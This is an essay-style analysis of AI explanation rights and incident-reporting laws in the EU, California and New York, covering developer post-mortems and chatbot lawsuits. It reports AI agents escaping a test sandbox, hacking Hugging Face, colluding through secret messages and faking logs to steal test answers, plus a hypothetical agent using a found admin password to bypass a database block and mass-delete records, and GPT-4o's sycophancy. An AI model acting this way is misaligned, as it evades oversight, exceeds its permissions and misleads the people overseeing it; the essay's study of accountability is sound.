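Many lawyers would reply that the law has never required a complete account of the mechanism behind a decision. As Górski points out, judges don't have to provide a record of which neurons fired. They set out the facts, the law and an argument connecting them, and an appeal court decides whether the argument is good. The EU's AI Act seems to require a similar kind of explanation. Article 86, which Darapaneni and colleagues quote, entitles some people to learn what part the system played in a decision about them and what the decision's main elements were. Even a complete and accurate description of a large model's mechanism would be useless to most applicants.

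The reply is mostly right, and the CJEU's own suggestion of a counterfactual supports it. But the Court also required a description of the principles "actually applied", so a reason must accurately reflect how the decision was made as well as be useful.

Suppose a bank's model refuses a man credit because of his postcode, and a language model writes him a letter giving his debts as the reason. His debts are high, and the bank could lawfully have refused him for that. The letter is clear and tells him what to do, but the reason it gives is false. He may spend two years paying off his debts and get another refusal, and he will never learn that he could have objected to the use of his postcode. The scoring company's "equal weighting" answer to CK may have had the same fault.

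The comparison with judges overlooks that a judge who gives reasons has also made the decision and has to stand by those reasons on appeal. A bank employee could do the same by reconsidering the application and refusing it because of the debts. The letter would then accurately state how the bank decided. If the employee only signs what the software produced, the letter remains false. The Amsterdam appeal court's demand for evidence of real human review would help distinguish these cases.

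A company can meet the CJEU's test without explaining every weight, if each statement in its letter is true of the model that made the decision. "Either defect was enough for a refusal" meets the test, and anyone with access to the model can check it. "The unpaid bill accounted for half of the decision" correctly reports a Shapley value, but most people would take it to mean that removing the bill would help. Before sending a letter, a company could rerun the model without the reasons it names, separately and together, and see whether the result changes as the letter implies.

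When a language model makes the decision by itself, this kind of testing can support a few specific statements, but it is hard to be sure that nothing important is missing. An organisation that must give people reasons would often do better to use the model to extract information from documents and a fixed rule to make the decision. At a bank, for example, the model might extract a monthly income of €2,100 from a payslip, and the rule would compare it with a published minimum. If the extracted figure is wrong, the applicant can see and correct it. The fixed rule will leave out information that a language model might have used, such as a letter explaining that the applicant starts a better job next month. Someone at the bank could read that letter and decide whether to make an exception.

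## What frontier AI developers must say after a failure

When a frontier AI system does serious damage, officials need to know what happened and whether it could happen again. Since 2025 the EU and several American states have required developers to report such events. The American laws require a description of the event, while the EU's code of practice also requires a root cause analysis.

Suppose a home-care company with branches in Dublin and New York wants to remove duplicate customer records. It uses an AI agent, a program in which a model carries out tasks with little supervision. The agent deletes 40,000 records, including thousands that were not duplicates. The model's developer could describe the event in two sentences: "On 3 March an agent running on our model deleted 40,000 records belonging to a care company. The company has recovered most of them."

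A root cause analysis would also explain what led to the deletion. The agent had treated any two people with the same name and birth year as one person. When the database blocked the deletion, the agent found an administrator's password in a setup file and used it. The software firm that built the agent had let it read every file, and the developer had never tested what its model does when something blocks a task. From the two-sentence description, other companies would learn only that agents sometimes delete data. With the fuller account, they could move their passwords out of setup files, and the developer could add the missing test.

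### California and New York

California's frontier AI law has been in force since 1 January 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. They must report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four things:

- someone gains access to a model's weights, changes them or takes them without permission, and this results in death or injury;
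- a catastrophic risk causes harm, where "catastrophic" means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident;
- loss of control of a model causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and not in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

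The developer must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering the incident. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer that learns more later may amend its report but doesn't have to, so it can comply without finding out why the incident happened.

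The public won't see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office will produce an annual summary with anonymised figures. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This gives officials some protection against an invented cause, but not against a false explanation of a smaller failure. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but face no penalty under the law if they don't.

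New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies California's four kinds of incident almost word for word. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) requires reports to have the same contents as California's, but sets a deadline of 72 hours.

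The New York deadline also starts earlier, when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one has. Suppose engineers find strong evidence of an incident on a Monday, and managers spend three weeks deciding whether the event qualifies. The New York report is due on Thursday of the first week, but in California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only when the managers decided.

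New York's regulator can also consider requiring "post-critical safety incident information", according to Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026). It could use this provision to demand a root cause analysis a few weeks after the first report. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427* lists penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. On 17 November, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the act, as EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reported.

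Illinois also has a frontier AI law that includes incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). If states each receive their own confidential reports, they might all miss a pattern across the reports. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes sharing the reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

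### The break-in that California did not count

The first big test of California's law came in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that its agents had exploited a software flaw during an internal test, reached the internet without permission and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to the San Francisco news site Mission Local, the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test OpenAI had set them. They left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 joined the attack.

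At a state hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said the incident "did not meet the threshold" for a report. The statute doesn't make that obvious. Faking a log looks like deception aimed at the developer's monitoring. The exception for tests covers only those designed to elicit such deception, and OpenAI was testing hacking skill. But the deception must also show a materially increased risk of a catastrophe, and nobody died or lost anything close to $1 billion. An official could reasonably decide that it didn't show this, though I expect another would decide the opposite.

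The Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". That limit is fair, since an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports will miss the serious ones. But the legislature wanted reports so that the state could monitor emerging dangers, and a break-in by hundreds of cooperating agents is a good example. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

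California's attorney general has since announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November, state officials recommended wider incident reporting, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), but none of these recommendations is law yet. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes the existing approach as trusting companies to manage and disclose risks while the government verifies what they say. It concludes that California still needs to ensure that companies report enough about serious incidents, and a short and plain statement gives officials very little to verify.

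### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 55 of the EU AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold, has this risk. Developers of these models must track and document serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay".

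A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

- death or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

One injured person is enough, and so is serious property damage well below $1 billion.

The details are in a voluntary code. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025), in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, set deadlines that depend on the harm:

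| What the model led to | First report due after the developer becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

A developer must report an incident even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was responsible, according to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025). The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) lists what the developer must report: the timeline, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model's involvement, corrective actions and a root cause analysis. That analysis must cover the outputs that led to the incident and what contributed to them, including any safeguards that failed.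 The developer must then send an update every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

The code's schedule lets a developer report what it knows and correct the account later. This addresses the best objection to requiring a root cause analysis, which is that nobody knows the cause in the first few days. A developer that had to name a cause immediately would guess, and might then defend the guess.

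The duties in Article 55 have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026, for example by demanding information or access to a model. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that a developer may ignore the code and show that it complies with the Act in another way. Meta declined to sign the code, so it has the same legal duty but hasn't promised to follow the code's schedule.

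Article 73 covers a different group, the providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those used to choose job applicants or score borrowers. A provider must report an incident to the authority in the country where it happened, normally within 15 days, but within 10 for a death and 2 for a serious infrastructure failure. It must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters because providers naturally respond to a model's failure by changing its instructions or replacing it, after which nobody can reproduce what it did.

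act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* adds that the Commission wants companies to document relevant information continuously, because by the time they notice an incident the evidence may be scattered or overwritten. The Commission also makes clear that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, EU negotiators agreed to postpone the main high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. This may in effect delay Article 73 too, because it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. Someone could still argue that Article 73 already applies, because it is in a different chapter from the postponed rules.

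### The right to an explanation in Article 86

The same uncertainty affects Article 86, the AI Act's right to an explanation. It was also due to start on 2 August 2026 and also depends on the high-risk classification, so people will probably get little use out of it before December 2027.

If an organisation bases a decision about a person on the output of a high-risk system, it must give that person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements. This right to an explanation applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The covered uses include education, employment, benefits, credit, policing, migration and the courts, but not critical infrastructure.

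Article 86 of the EU AI Act can apply even when a decision isn't solely automated. The Uber driver lost his claim to an explanation of the software's logic because someone had interviewed him. He would have a much better case under Article 86, since the Act treats software used to end a working relationship as high-risk.

However, the duty falls on the organisation that uses the system. If an employer rejects an applicant with the help of a chatbot, the applicant must ask the employer, which may not know why the chatbot gave her a low rating. The article gives her no right to question the model's developer. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide it, so a person refused credit by a fully automated system would still rely on the GDPR. EU or national law can also restrict the right. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but detecting financial fraud is not, so the right doesn't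 cover some of the people most likely to be falsely accused.

Article 86 would not help anyone whose records the care company's agent deleted, because deleting a file by mistake is not a decision about a person.

### Who would have to report the deleted records

In this hypothetical case, the agent's model is above both computing thresholds, the New York law is in force, and the EU has not postponed any of its rules. In one version, the care company loses $2 million rebuilding its records and nobody is hurt. In the other, the agent deletes a note about a patient's allergy, and a nurse gives the patient a drug that makes him seriously ill.

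| Law | $2 million lost, nobody hurt | A patient becomes seriously ill |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | No report | A short description within 15 days, if this was a "loss of control" |
| New York's RAISE Act | No report | The same description within 72 hours, on the same condition |
| EU Article 55, following the code | Possibly, within 15 days | A report within 15 days, including a root cause analysis |
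| EU Article 73 | No report, because a filing agent is not high-risk | No report, for the same reason |
| GDPR | The care company tells the data protection authority within 72 hours | The same, and it probably has to tell the people affected |

The threshold in the American laws is 500 times larger than the financial loss. Those laws count intangible property, so the records qualify as property. The agent evaded the care company's controls, but the deception rule covers only attempts to deceive the model's developer. In the EU, the developer would have to decide whether losing the records is serious harm to property, which is arguable for records that the company can rebuild.

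If the patient becomes ill, what the American laws require depends on the phrase "loss of control", which they do not define. To do something the database had blocked, the agent used a password nobody had given it, which sounds like a loss of control. But the developer could argue that the care company could have stopped the agent at any moment and that the agent was carrying out its assigned task. Both readings are reasonable, and the developer first decides which is right. It would help if regulators published examples of what counts as a loss of control.

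The GDPR is the law most likely to apply in both cases, although it is not about AI. Under the GDPR, accidentally destroying personal data is a breach. The care company would have to describe the breach, its likely consequences and what it is doing about them, but would not have to explain the model's behaviour.

The developer might not hear about any of this, since the care company bought the agent from another firm. The EU code addresses this by requiring developers to monitor the news and incident databases, and to give customers and other outsiders a clear way to report incidents. The developer would still need the agent's activity log from the care company to work out why the agent looked for a password.

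### What developers have said about their own failures

Developers have published accounts of several failures without any law requiring them to. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. It first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. On 2 May it gave a better explanation in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. It had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The new reward had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check.

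OpenAI also described how it decided to release the model. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the standard tests and user trials looked good, and none of the tests before release measured flattery. The account is close to a proper root cause analysis because it covers the training change, the missing test and the people who overruled a warning. But OpenAI called its view of the technical cause an early assessment and published no measurements to support it. It could have trained the model again without the new reward and reported how much less the retrained model flattered people.

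xAI had a worse failure on 8 July 2025, when its chatbot Grok praised Hitler in posts on X. Four days later the company apologised and said that a change to code "upstream" of the bot had been active for 16 hours. The change had brought back old instructions, which made Grok copy the tone of users' posts, including extremist ones. xAI said it had found the responsible lines by experiment, and it quoted them, including one telling Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct.

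Quoting the lines was useful because outsiders could give the same instructions to a model and see what happens, but xAI did not publish its experiments. The historian Angus Johnston objected that Grok had started the antisemitism in one widely shared exchange, with no bigoted posts before it. If so, copying other users can't be the whole explanation. xAI also said the cause was independent of the underlying model. To establish that, it would need to show that other models behave just as badly with the same instructions. If they don't, Grok's training contributed too.

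OpenAI gave outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups, access to examine the Hugging Face break-in, and they published a report in late August. The report covered 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. At OpenAI's request, the investigators agreed not to examine whether its safeguards had worked, how far the security failures extended, or how well it had investigated and fixed them. They could therefore explain much of what the agents did but not why the company let it continue. A comparable report on the Robodebt scandal would have covered income averaging but left out the legal advice.

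The faked logs are a new difficulty. Investigators could rely on Horizon's error log, but OpenAI's agents had altered part of the record of their own behaviour. Companies need logs that agents cannot edit. The agents' written reasoning can't replace these logs, because it may not show their real motives, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) points out.

OpenAI has been more specific about its remedies. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes a two-week pause in some training while the company strengthened its test environments and monitoring. Fortune reports that new tools should raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and that staff must pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. Earlier, in July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon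 models* (2026) described failures that tests before deployment missed and that appeared only when staff used a long-running model, whose persistence gives it more chances to take unwanted actions. The company suspended access and turned the failures into new tests.

When OpenAI announced the two-week pause in August, its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company was first doing smaller training runs and tests to see how its models behaved, check its safeguards and gather more evidence that the models would act as intended. These precautions are sensible, but they do not explain why the earlier safeguards failed, as a root cause analysis would have to.

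| Failure | Cause the company named | Evidence it offered | Who checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery, April 2025 | A reward based on users' ratings, and no test for flattery | A detailed narrative | OpenAI |
| Grok's posts, July 2025 | Old instructions restored by a code change | The instructions, but not the experiments | xAI |
| Hugging Face break-in, summer 2026 | Agents exploited a software flaw to get answers to a test | OpenAI's report and an outside report | METR and Redwood Research, within agreed limits |
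| Long-running model, reported July 2026 | Persistence gave the model more chances to act in unwanted ways, and existing tests missed the failures | A description of the failures | OpenAI |

Frontier AI developers deserve some credit for publishing anything, and demanding too much might lead them to publish less. That is a reason to require explanations of failures by law, so that a company cannot avoid giving one by staying silent.

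### What courts have required in chatbot cases

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims tribunal in British Columbia held Air Canada responsible for its chatbot without finding out how it worked. Jake Moffatt needed a flight after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days. Another page on the airline's website correctly stated that customers could not claim the fare after travelling, and Air Canada refused to pay.

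Air Canada argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told Moffatt. The tribunal thought this amounted to calling the chatbot a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make sure the chatbot was accurate, and had not explained why customers should trust one part of its website more than another. Moffatt had a screenshot of the conversation, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. The airline had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

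The decision does not bind other courts, and the case was easy because the correct policy was on the airline's website. Still, the tribunal's approach suits this kind of claim. Moffatt had to show which refund policy the language model had given him, that it was wrong and that he had relied on it, but he didn't need to know why the model had generated it.

The lawsuits over users' deaths are harder, because there is no official policy to compare with the chatbot's words. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, which lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed most of Garcia's claims to continue. The judge was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the US Constitution. She also let Garcia argue that the app was a defective product, as long as those claims concerned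 its design and not the ideas expressed in it.

A claim about defective design calls for different evidence from a request for an explanation. Garcia needed to show that the company could have built a safer product, for example by checking users' ages or interrupting conversations about suicide. She did not have to establish why the model produced any particular sentence. The useful documents would be test results, complaints from other users and records of safety measures that the company considered and rejected.

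The May 2025 ruling made it possible for Garcia to demand such documents but did not order the company to disclose any. In January 2026, Character.AI agreed to settle her case and several others, so no trial made the evidence public. Garcia had told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2025 that the company would not let her see her son's final messages because it considered them confidential trade secrets. A company might understandably claim a scoring formula as a trade secret, but it is much harder to see why its commercial interests should keep a mother from reading what its product told her child.

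The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They already had many of his conversations with ChatGPT and quoted them in their complaint. OpenAI replied that the quotations lacked context and filed the transcripts under seal, so the judge and the family could read them but the public could not. The transcripts show what ChatGPT told one boy, but not what OpenAI knew about the risk or how ChatGPT responded to other people in his position.

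Courts can order much broader disclosure, as a copyright case against OpenAI shows. News publishers wanted to know how often ChatGPT reproduced their articles, and in January 2026 a federal judge in New York upheld an order for the company to hand over 20 million anonymised conversations. A family trying to prove that a chatbot regularly fails suicidal users could ask for a similar sample, but it would need stronger privacy protection because those conversations are likely to be far more personal than requests for news.
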